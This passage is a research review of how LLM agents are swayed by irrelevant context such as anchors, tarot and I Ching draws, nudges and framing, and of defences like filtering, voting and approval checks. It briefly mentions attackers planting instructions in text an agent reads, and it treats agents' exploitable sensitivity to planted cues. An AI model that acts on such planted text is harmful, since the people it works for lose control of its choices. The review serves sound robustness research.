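Fairly recent models do show anchoring on judgment questions. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, short management scenarios with and without an anchor. The models answered on a scale, and all seven moved toward the anchor. The average shift was 16% of the scale's length, or between one and two steps on an eleven-point scale, and averages for individual models ranged from 11% to 20%. Only five scenarios tested anchoring, but the effect was still significant when Kraishan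 treated each scenario as one observation ($p = 0.037$ after correction). Anchoring was the only one of the six biases in the study that reliably appeared in the same direction as in people.

### Reasoning and warnings

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, because the two reasoning models they tested had the lowest overall anchoring rates, at 22% and 25% of questions. But GPT-4o's rate was 27%, and with about 100 questions per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. However, an opening offer contains information about the other side, so it is a different kind of anchor from an arbitrary number.

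Reasoning models also differ from other models in size and training, so Kraishan's experiment is more informative because it varied how long the same model reasoned. Anchoring didn't reliably decline with more reasoning. The requested limits on reasoning often had little effect, so the analysis uses the number of reasoning tokens each model actually produced. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none to an average of about 600, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 regularly exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment's five scenarios are too few to rule out a small benefit, and it doesn't cover models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

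Prompt instructions meant to reduce anchoring have had mixed results. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) compared answers given after high and low hints, and in 151 of 162 differences the higher answer followed the higher hint. According to Jhang's summary, the effect persisted in the stronger GPT models when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the hint. However, some of the hints were expert opinions, which are reasonable to use.

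Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. Asking the models to think carefully didn't help. The share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 35% to 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. A two-stage prompt, in which the model first set a standard for its answer and then responded, lowered Llama's share to 25%. Qwen's share hardly changed because the model became less sensitive to comparative anchors but more sensitive to incidental ones.

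Kraishan tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the length of the scale, about a tenth of the total effect, and the result narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$). In apparent contrast, Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where its answer was anchored. The findings are compatible because a number that influences the answer is also likely to come up in the reasoning, and forcing the model to mention a number needn't increase that number's influence. Neither finding suggests that discussing an arbitrary item makes an agent immune to it.

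### Pathways inside the model

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that carry the effect. They treated a model as a set of components, mainly attention heads and the layers that process each token separately, joined by connections. Their measure was the right answer's lead over the anchor's option in raw score, which shrinks when the anchor appears. They then proceeded as follows:

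1. They ran the control prompt and the anchored prompt and recorded the activity in the network.
2. They ranked the connections by how much each appeared to contribute to the shrinking lead.
3. They ran the control prompt again, kept the highest-ranked connections unchanged, and replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from the anchored run.
4. They measured how much of the lead survived.

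If most of the lead remains when only a few connections keep their original activity, those connections carry most of the anchor's effect. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. A ranking based on low anchors also worked nearly as well for high anchors as one based on high anchors, and vice versa. The models therefore seem to process both kinds of anchor through largely the same pathways, so one intervention might weaken both.

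Such an intervention might not survive further training. For low anchors, intervening on the top 5% of connections in the base version of Qwen preserved 92% of the lead that the anchor would otherwise have removed. This fell to 29% when the researchers chose the connections by their ranking in the instruction-tuned version instead.

The location of the pathways also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues had traced anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions and concluded that it is "shallow", arising in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues likewise found the pathways concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but in Qwen they were mostly in the middle and later layers. All four models are small, so the pathways in larger ones may differ.

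### 2,430 versions of one experiment

These experiments disagree about the size of the effect, and some of the disagreement may come from reasonable choices of design. The 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment that Vaccaro ran to argue for preregistration combine six such choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
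| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| Delivery | 3: comparative, embedded or incidental |
| Question | 5 |
| Outliers | 2: include or exclude |

Multiplying these gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices run from strongly negative to above 1.0, while typical human results lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Testing several models wouldn't necessarily expose selective reporting. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different families after selecting those three results from a much larger set.

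The wide range of estimates is compatible with a real anchoring effect, though Vaccaro takes no position on whether there is one. With thousands of estimates, some will be extreme by chance. The index is also noisier when the anchors are close together, because the difference between them is the denominator. If chance makes two medians differ by 5, the index is 0.1 with anchors 50 apart and 1.0 with anchors 5 apart. Some of the variation is probably real. GPT-4o, for instance, was anchored on about a third of the comparative questions in SynAnchors and not on the rest, so an experiment with one question could easily find anchoring or find none.

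For random symbolic text, the most useful comparison would be between the three delivery methods. Each accounts for 810 specifications, and only those with incidental anchors resemble a random draw. Vaccaro's paper plots all three methods together without separate results, so its range can't be used to estimate how models react to plainly irrelevant numbers. Vaccaro has published the data, and a reanalysis could compare the average index for each method while holding the model, system prompt, distance and question fixed.

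### From numbers to cards

A card has no position on the scale of the agent's answers. An experimenter could create one by rating every card from 0 (retreat) to 10 (attack), rating the agent's orders the same way, and computing an index. But the result would depend on the raters, and an index of 1 would no longer mean that the agent had repeated what it saw. Match rates and mutual information are more practical for cards because they don't need a common scale.

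The anchoring results don't set an upper or lower limit on the effect of a card. A number is a possible answer, so a model can be anchored just by repeating it. Most cards don't name a possible action, so they can't influence an agent this way, but they can offer advice, which a number can't do. The findings on confidence are more likely to carry over, since a card should also have the most influence when the agent sees little difference between its options.

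Some divination texts contain numbers, so anchoring can be tested directly. The hexagrams of the I Ching are numbered from 1 to 64. An experimenter could give an agent a random hexagram and its number, then ask it to estimate a quantity that could plausibly fall in that range, such as the percentage of its armies it will lose in the next ten rounds. The slope of a line fitted to the estimates against the hexagram numbers would be an anchoring index. A second group of agents could see the same numbers on a slot machine. If the slopes matched, the number would probably explain that part of the hexagram's influence. A steeper slope for the hexagrams would suggest that presenting a number as part of an oracle gives it extra weight, provided that the hexagrams' advice doesn't become more pessimistic as the numbers rise.

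## Using a random draw on purpose

There are two arguments for giving an agent a random draw on purpose. The first is that it makes the agent unpredictable. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, a player whose moves an opponent can guess will lose, so the best strategy is to choose at random, which LLMs do badly by themselves. The second is that a random text adds variety and may bring up a good option the agent would have missed. Han gained nothing from its oracle, but each argument needs its own test, because unpredictability only requires that chance decides the action, while variety depends on what the text leads the agent to think of.

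### A tarot deck for coding agents

Trail of Bits, a security company, designed its Let Fate Decide add-on for choices the user leaves open. The agent should draw cards when a request is vague, when the user delegates with phrases like "whatever", "wing it" or "YOLO", or when it is about to pick arbitrarily between valid approaches. It shouldn't draw when the instructions are clear or one approach is obviously right. If the user seems to want precision, it should ask questions instead.

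A script shuffles the 22 Major Arcana and the 56 suit cards separately, then deals one Major Arcana card and two suit cards to each of the 12 houses of the zodiac. Each card has a 50% chance of being reversed (upside down). Each house stands for a question about the work, such as what needs clarifying (the third) or where the blind spot is (the twelfth). The agent reads a file on every house and card, combines them into one reading and applies it to the task. In an example from Trail of Bits, a user says "just make it work somehow", and the first house gets the Magician, the Five of Swords reversed and the Ten of Pentacles. The agent takes this as advice to be resourceful, avoid combative work on edge cases and write maintainable code.

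The script reports how much randomness the spread contains. Even without counting which card landed in which house, the total is

$$\log_2\binom{22}{12} + \log_2\binom{56}{24} + 36 \approx 19.3 + 52.0 + 36 \approx 107 \text{ bits}$$

The positions of the cards roughly double this.

As with the OpenClaw add-on, the agent may not simulate a draw if the script fails. It gets one draw per decision, and the user's requirements always take priority over the cards. In security work, the agent may use a card to choose what to inspect next, but it needs evidence, such as a test or a code review, to dismiss a risk. This rule makes sense because inspecting a harmless file wastes a few minutes, while ignoring a real flaw could let an attacker in. Trail of Bits offers no test of whether the readings improve an agent's work.

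### How badly LLMs randomise

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

Newer models do no better. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to match their choices to nine target probabilities from 1% to 99%. Their choices missed the targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A model that always picked the likelier option would miss by at least 15.4 points, so these models were hardly randomizing. When Foster gave them a random-number tool, the error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what sampling noise alone would produce.

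When the models were shown their earlier choices, they were still predictable, but in a different way. With a target of 50%, five of the six switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about half for a fair coin, so an opponent could have beaten them by predicting a switch each time.

Text in the context can also bias an LLM's random choices. In *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) replaced the number generator of a simple slot machine with gpt-oss-20b. Each reel had ten numbers, so a 10 should have come up about 10% of the time. In comparable set-ups without a lucky number, it came up 1.7% of the time in one mode of play and 8.8% in the other. When the prompt named 10 as a lucky number, the rates rose to 15.9% and 15.3%. An unrelated mention of 10 o'clock had almost no effect. The context could bias an agent's made-up tarot draw in the same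 way, which supports the ban on simulated draws.

### Knowing when to randomise

Even an agent with a perfect source of randomness has to recognise when to use it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested this with a game inspired by the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by choosing cleverly which horse to enter in each. Two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both enter a horse they haven't used yet, and the player with the faster horse wins a point.

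The equilibrium strategy is to pick at random from the remaining horses. If one player does this, the other's horses meet opponents in random order, so no plan can do better than break even on average.

In every round, Yang's software privately offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore. Yang tested five models, classing two as weak (Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini) and three as strong (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Every pairing, including each model against itself, played ten tournaments under each of three prompts. One prompt told the Tian Ji story and encouraged clever play, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random choice is the equilibrium.

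Yang then compared how likely a model's choices would be if it usually took the offered horse with how likely they would be if it ignored the offer. A model that accepts every offer scores about 600 to 1 in favour of randomising, while one that accepts none until the last round, when only one horse is left, scores about 240 to 1 against.

The weak models scored low under every prompt. Doubao, for example, kept using its fastest horse early. The strong models scored high when the prompt named random choice as the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. Because that prompt nearly states the answer, the result is better evidence that these models can use a random draw when told to than that they can work out when they need one.

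Against weak opponents, the strong models mostly ignored the random horse, and they won more often. This was sensible, because random play protects a player from exploitation but gives up the chance to exploit others. It only breaks even on average, even against an opponent that always leads with its fastest horse. But the individual match results are noisy. If two players were equal, one or the other would still win at least eight of ten tournaments about 11% of the time, ignoring ties.

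Foster's models also played a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option from two to eight times the base amount. At equilibrium, that player should still choose this option only half the time, because the opponent could otherwise avoid it. With the highest prize, all six models chose it at least 95% of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment. In the sample of reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 always computed the right probabilities and then argued for a single choice.

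The random-number tool brought Haiku and Luna close to equilibrium, but Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions with the two larger prizes. For Gemma 4 and three other models, Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied their choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium.

### How interpretation loses the randomness

A card, unlike a random number, needs interpretation, and this can undo the randomness. Suppose an agent has three options and reads 70% of the cards as support for its favourite and 15% as support for each of the others. The shuffle is perfectly fair, but the entropy of the agent's choice is only

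$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 2 \times 0.15\log_2 0.15 \approx 1.18 \text{ bits}$$

An even choice among three options has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of entropy. The seemingly small loss of entropy gives an opponent a large advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, if the favourite is rock, an opponent who always plays paper will win 70% of the games and lose 15%. Against an even mix, the same opponent would win and lose equally often.

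Drawing more cards doesn't solve this, because a choice among three options can carry at most 1.58 bits, however many the spread contains. A 36-card reading may even give an agent more ways to justify what it already preferred, although the add-on includes an instruction to be honest when a reading challenges the agent's instinct.

A table that assigns every possible draw to an action avoids the loss, provided that someone fixes it before the draw. With three options, each can get 26 of the 78 tarot cards. The table can also give options unequal probabilities. For example, an agent that should attack a quarter of the time could attack on 16 of the 64 hexagrams. Ideally, the software looks up the action and carries it out, because an agent that can reconsider may return to its favourite.

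With such a table, though, the card's meaning no longer matters, so a random number would work just as well. The need for unpredictability is therefore a good reason to give agents a random-number generator, but not tarot cards.

Some models can make random choices without an external random-number generator. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and convert it into a choice. The models often added up the characters' numerical codes, divided by the number of options and used the remainder. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the accuracy of a software random-number generator. In 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, a model using the method scored about zero on average, as a random player would. It did worse when simply told to play randomly.

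The sum works because biases in the characters tend to cancel out. If the characters are independent and each one's remainder is 0.25 from an even three-way split in total-variation distance, then by Misaki and Akiba's formula the remainder of a ten-character sum is within 0.001 of even. The method can fail if a model uses only the first character or is too small to do the arithmetic reliably.

### Divination as a randomiser

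Some anthropologists have argued that divination served as a randomiser. The best-known case comes from Omar K. Moore, who in 1957 analysed the hunting rites of the Montagnais and Naskapi peoples of Quebec. According to Barrett and Doughty's *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (1999), the hunters turned to divination when caribou were scarce. They slowly heated an animal's shoulder blade over a fire until it cracked, then read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt.

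Moore thought this kept the hunters from repeatedly returning to places where they had recently succeeded, because the cracks had no connection with earlier hunts. Otherwise, the caribou could have learned to avoid those places. The hunters also held the bone in a prescribed position, which left less room for interpretation, much as a fixed table does for an agent.

The main objection to Moore's theory is that the hunters were trying to find caribou, not to randomise their routes. In the book *Divination*, Hong (2025) argues that divination is what it appears to be, a method for obtaining information, and criticises functional theories for rationalising it after the fact. This doesn't refute Moore, because a practice can help people for reasons they don't know. But Hong also points out that people preferentially report successful predictions, so divination could have persisted even if it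 never improved a hunt. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence that it was useful. Moore's theory needs separate evidence that the bones varied the hunters' routes and that this variation helped them catch more caribou.

### Random text and the range of answers

Symbolic text is easier to justify when the goal is variety, because a card's content might suggest something new. So far, though, unrelated text has produced only small gains.

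Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked models 100 questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically gave only 16 different names among its 1,000 answers to a question, and putting a random word before the question raised this to 17 or 18. The random word helped the small model Gemma 3 4B much more, raising its count from 18 to 35 on questions without a qualifier such as "popular". Adding more words didn't help further.

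Agrawal and Goyal also tried meaningless strings on Gemma, which could have shown whether the words' meaning mattered. But the published results for strings match those for words in every figure, so one set may be a copying error. They didn't measure the quality of the answers, though they noticed no decline.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to an oracle. They asked GPT-4o for new product ideas for college students, adding various random material to the prompt. Their score measures how much the ideas differ from each other, not how good they are.

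| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nothing added | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, random design constraint | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, random persona | 0.757 |
| Students | 0.773 |

The sonnets' gain of 0.007 is within the margin of error. Sonnets meet all three conditions for random symbolic text, so this is close to a null result for the variety argument. The personas and constraints worked much better, probably because they changed the task. A nursing student who works night shifts has particular needs, and requiring a product to fold flat into an envelope rules out most familiar ideas. Stranger additions didn't reliably help. For example, physically impossible constraints produced less variety than extreme but possible ones.

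*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses chance more effectively. The model first names the decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and main character. It then lists options for the first decision, a random-number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that pick. With 128 responses per request, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.6 for diversity on open-ended chat, meaning roughly that many clearly different answers. When the model picked from its own lists, the score fell to 5.3 because the model favoured options near the middle. Only responses that reached 95% of the model's usual quality counted, so the gain didn't come from bad answers.

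Geng and colleagues also tested random strings of characters as inspiration, but their own method covered as wide a range with about seven responses as the strings did with 256. Strings seem to work better when the model has a procedure for using them. With Misaki and Akiba's method, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.2 distinct answers out of eight on a test of open-ended questions, compared with 4.7 when the prompt simply asked for diversity. Its usefulness score was 5.9, about the same as its 6.0 at a higher temperature.

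These methods support using chance to choose among relevant options, which is different from reading an unrelated text for inspiration. Let Fate Decide combines elements of both. Its cards have nothing to do with the task, but its twelve houses come with sensible questions about the task that are the same in every reading. If an agent notices a risk it would have missed, the question about blind spots may be the reason, in which case a fixed checklist would have worked without any cards.

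An experimenter could test this by giving coding agents a program with known flaws. One group would get only the twelve questions, another the questions with cards, and a third the questions with a random pick from a list of things to inspect. The experimenter should count how many different flaws each group finds over, say, 20 runs, along with its false alarms. The cards would have to do better than the questions alone to justify drawing them, and better than the random picks to justify using tarot instead of a plain list.

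## What the evidence implies for the robustness of agents

Because agents choose partly by chance, an agent is robust here if the probability of each action stays the same when only uninformative context changes. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) define robustness this way for games and score a model on the two descriptions of a game that produce the most different behaviour. They also point out that a model can pass by ignoring the game entirely. An agent that holds in every position, for example, is perfectly robust but useless, so a developer has to measure competence as well as robustness.

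### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Let $d(z)$ be the total-variation distance between the distributions of an agent's choices with text $z$ and with a control text. Average sensitivity, $\sum_z P(z)\,d(z)$, is the mean shift when text $z$ is drawn from the deck with probability $P(z)$. Worst-case sensitivity, $\max_z d(z)$, is the largest shift that any text in the deck produces.

Suppose an agent takes a risky option 30% of the time under the control text, and each of the 78 tarot cards makes that choice more likely, by 2 percentage points on average, but one card raises it by 20. If the agent draws a card at random for each decision, it takes the risky option 32% of the time, which is 20 extra risky choices in 1,000 decisions. If someone who knows about the strong card supplies it every time, the rate is 50%, or 200 extra risky choices.

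Random draws are good for estimating the average but can easily miss the worst case. The strong card has a 27% chance of never coming up in 100 draws. In Chan's I Ching games, each hexagram came up at most about three times on average, so the null result is almost no evidence about the most influential one.

The average effect is the right measure for a tarot add-on with a fair shuffle, but the worst case matters when an agent reads text written by other people, especially if they benefit from its choice. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* examines more than six million Etsy listings and estimates that, after ChatGPT's release, they came to contain 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about how agents select products, over 40% of the largest possible increase. This suggests that sellers' text is changing in ways that matter to agents, though not that any agent made a worse purchase. An agent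 that ignores every tarot card could still be vulnerable to a separate security problem, in which an attacker plants outright instructions in text the agent will read.

### The basket game

The best evidence on how strongly agents respond to minor cues comes from research on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer a choice without removing any option. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave fourteen models a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. Each cell hides the number of those prizes in that basket, from 0 to 10. The prizes' point values always add up to 30, so a basket picked blindly is worth about 5 × 30 = 150 points. The player can spend points, usually 2 per cell, to reveal cells before picking a basket. Near-optimal play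 earns about 184 points after subtracting the points spent.

Cherep and colleagues added several kinds of nudge:

- A default offers the player one basket before any cells are revealed. It is always the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their point values.
- A suggestion recommends a random basket and reveals one of its cells for free, either at the start or after the player has made a provisional choice.
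- A highlight cuts the cost of revealing cells in one random row from 3 points to 1.

The table compares people with the models that responded significantly more strongly than people did. The models' figures for early suggestions come from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), a preliminary version with eight models.

| Response to the nudge | People | More sensitive models |
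|---|---|---|
| Chooses the default | 88% | 94–100% |
| Takes an early suggestion | 35% | 62–99% |
| Takes a late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% |
| Looks first in the highlighted row when another prize is worth more | 57% | 83–100% |

Without the label, people picked the would-be default 51% of the time, and most models were close to that, so the label changed the models' choices more than people's. But OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people on any of the four measures, and two models took late suggestions less often than people did, at 7% and 13%.

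Responding more strongly than people do isn't necessarily a mistake. In the preliminary version, GPT-4o always accepted the default and earned about 180 points, compared with 175 for people, because the default was usually a good basket and accepting it didn't use up any points. Without a default, GPT-4o earned 163. People earned about the same with or without random suggestions, but GPT-4o fell from 171 points to below 160 when the suggestion came early.

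Asking the models to think step by step, or showing them games that people had played, didn't remove the excess sensitivity, but giving reasoning models more time to reason often did. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time and early suggestions 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did, and its response to early suggestions no longer differed significantly from theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on highlights, where more reasoning made it look in a less valuable highlighted row more often.

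### Why a nudge isn't a random draw

An agent should give no weight to a randomly drawn tarot card when making a decision. A nudge, however, is a weak cue, so some response is reasonable, and an experimenter has to judge whether the agent responds too much.

All three nudges in the basket game can be useful to a player. The default depends on the baskets' contents. The highlight makes information cheaper, which can justify looking first at a slightly less valuable prize. Even a random suggestion includes a fact. In one example from the preliminary version, the suggestion is basket 6, and the reason given is that it has 8 A prizes. At 19 points each, those prizes total 152 points, more than an average basket is worth, so an agent could sensibly take the basket without looking further.

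In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep also distinguishes nudges from attacks, saying that developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but that "nudges will always exist". For example, a web shop has to list some product first.

Newer models still respond strongly to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online grocery, each picking one product in each of six categories. The agents used six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents saw one product already selected, and others saw a message that other shoppers preferred that product.

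| | No nudge | Preselected | Preferred by other shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 50% | 92% | 96% |
| High reasoning | 50% | 86% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues nudged half the agents toward each product, so a model that always preferred the same brand would score 50%, as would an indifferent one. The averages therefore can't show whether the nudges broke ties or overrode real preferences. Reasoning strengthened the agents' response to popularity but weakened their response to a preselected box, perhaps because popularity is evidence of quality.

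These results make it plausible that agents also give some weight to cues with no value, but they don't establish it. None of these experiments included a random text, and Han apparently didn't follow its hexagrams.

### The same game in different words or units

Experimenters can also keep a game's incentives fixed and change only how they describe the game. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which older models played a Prisoner's Dilemma framed as either a business meeting or a conversation between friends. GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version and cooperated 99% of the time in the friendly one. Its robustness score for this game is about 0.05, where 1 means identical behaviour. The weaker GPT-3.5 scores about 0.94, mainly because it seldom cooperated in either version.

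However, friendship is a meaningful detail, since friends usually care about each other's payoffs. *Framing Matters* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on LLMs tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner manipulation, multiplying every penalty in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In game theory, this changes the units but doesn't change the best strategy, so an agent that only minimizes its penalties should behave identically at every scale. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games in five languages, making 200,000 decisions.

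| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues ran a permutation test on whole games and found that all five models' gaps were significantly larger than chance would produce. The models also moved in different directions, so their shifts partly cancelled out in the five-model average, which varied by only 15 points, compared with Grok's 64.

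The scale also changed the effect of other instructions. At the two smallest scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At larger scales the instructions worked as expected, so a developer who tested a persona only with large numbers would have missed the reversal.

Each model's sensitivity to the scale varied by a factor of about two between languages. Language may not be the only cause, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. The comparison between scales within each language doesn't have this problem.

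Adding numbers to a story can also change what models choose. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put explicit payoffs into realistic scenarios, models in the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash chose the best outcome for the group 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Robustness evidently varies a lot between models of the same generation, so a developer can't know whether a particular model is robust without testing it.

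### The argument for sensitivity

The main objection to treating sensitivity as a defect is that models are useful because they respond to context. A user can describe an unusual refund policy in one sentence, and the agent will apply it without retraining. Small details often matter, and an agent can't always know in advance which ones. If developers trained agents to disregard weak cues, the agents might also miss a customer's passing mention that the parcel arrived broken.

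Results from the basket game support this view. In a further test, Cherep and colleagues revealed six cells at the start and varied how informative they were. GPT-5 made better use of this information and earned more. Its earnings rose from 172 points with randomly chosen cells to 180 with the most useful ones, while GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138 whichever cells it saw.

But the objection doesn't justify responding to a card that the agent knows came from a shuffle. The evidence supports making agents respond to a text in proportion to how informative it is, which is a narrower goal than making them less sensitive overall. People partly did this with highlights, looking first in the highlighted row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% when it didn't. GPT-5 Mini looked there 95% of the time even when another prize was worth more. Random text is useful for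 testing this ability because we know it should have no effect on the agent's decision.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to remove irrelevant text before the agent decides. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) report that this works best when nearly all of it is removed. They asked models questions about long collections of documents and varied the share of misleading ones, which were on the right topic but lacked the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of misleading documents caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

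Their explanation is that documents compete for a fixed amount of attention. If a misleading document attracts $k$ times as much attention as a harmless one, and misleading documents make up a share $p$ of the collection, the attention left for the right document is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + p(k-1)}$$

of what it would be without them. In Gao and colleagues' illustration, attention falls by 76% at $p = 0.1$, which implies that $k$ is about 33. Removing half of the misleading documents would then restore attention only from 24% to 39% of its original level. Getting back to 90% would mean cutting their share to about 0.35%, or less than one document in 200. It is therefore better to keep such text out than to filter most of it later. A stray tarot card is probably less harmful than a document on the right topic, since it doesn't resemble an answer.

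Filtering can also remove information the agent needs. In an example from *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), a filter discarded the sentence containing the relevant fact, and the model answered that the context had no such information. Oracle text is easier to handle because the software can identify it by its source and delete it without judging its relevance.

Telling a model to ignore a text is easy but unreliable. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard problems along with a failed attempt at each. On 13 competition maths problems, one failed attempt lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 88% to 82%. Accuracy remained well below its original level on most tests even when the researchers told the models that the attempt was wrong. A failed solution is much more relevant to the task than a card, so a card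 may be easier for a model to disregard. But the instruction "Ignoring the image" didn't reliably work in Ong's experiment either, where the pictures were irrelevant.

Longer reasoning has a clearer benefit in the basket game, but it is expensive. For GPT-5 with a default, Cherep and colleagues estimate that low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning more than 100 times as much. Halimeh and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the cue. Reasoning weakened the pull of a preselected product but slightly strengthened that of a popular one. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring.

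Another option is to run the agent several times with different draws and take a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues found that voting among independent attempts steadily improved GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, while having it revise its own earlier attempts made it worse. Voting also limits the influence of any one card. Take the invented agent that chooses the risky option 30% of the time, and run it nine times:

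- With no cards, the risky option wins the vote 10% of the time.
- If one run draws the strong card and the other eight have no card, it wins 13% of the time.
- If the strong card is in a document that all nine runs read, it wins 50% of the time.

Voting reduces the strong card's effect from 20 points to 3 when the card appears in one run, but doubles it to 40 when the card appears in every run. It therefore protects against an unlucky draw but not against someone who controls a source that the runs share. Voting also costs nine times as much to run and makes the agent more predictable, which is a drawback in games that reward randomness.

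Limiting what an agent stores in memory can stop a brief influence from lasting. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) warns that filters that keep whatever is new will store irrelevant facts, because a fact can be both new and useless. It proposes judging a text by how it changes the model's answers. Such a filter must check whether the answers improve, since an influential tarot card would change them too. A simpler rule would be to store only lessons that cite an observed event. Under this rule, the agent would store "Wei broke its promise in round 5" but not "Great Possession requires building alliances". It would also lose some useful generalisations, and how well the rule would work is unknown.

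For actions with serious consequences, developers can use ordinary software to enforce a spending limit or require a person's approval, regardless of what the agent has read. These checks don't depend on the model's robustness, but they will sometimes delay or block a legitimate action.

### A test for developers

A developer can estimate both average and worst-case sensitivity with one experiment. The numbers below suit the invented agent, with its 2-point average and one 20-point card:

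1. Write 36 fixed situations that the agent might face, including some in which its options are nearly tied. Decide in advance which action counts as risky and how large a shift would be unacceptable.
2. Run every situation three times with each of the 78 cards, starting with an empty memory each time. This takes 36 × 78 × 3 = 8,424 runs.
3. Do the same number of runs with several neutral control texts, matched to the cards in length, layout and any request to use the text.
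4. Compare the overall rates of risky choices. With this many runs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 32%.
5. Compare each card with the controls. Each card has 108 runs, which gives about a five-in-six chance of detecting the 20-point card after correcting for 78 tests.
6. Rerun the most influential cards. Among 78 cards with no effect, the largest apparent increase would still be about 11 points by chance.

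These calculations treat the runs as independent and assume that a card has the same effect in every situation. If the effect varies, the developer should also look for cards that shift decisions only in the near-ties. Randomly dividing the control runs among 78 dummy cards shows how large the average and maximum shifts would be if the cards had no effect.

Tests should also vary the position of the text and the labels of the options. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that three open models gave extra weight to the first and latest events in a game and consistently favoured certain action letters. A card at the end of the prompt might therefore have more influence than the same card in the middle. The models' stated beliefs were also usually less accurate than the information researchers could extract from their internal activity, which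 is a reason to score an agent's actions rather than its explanations of them.

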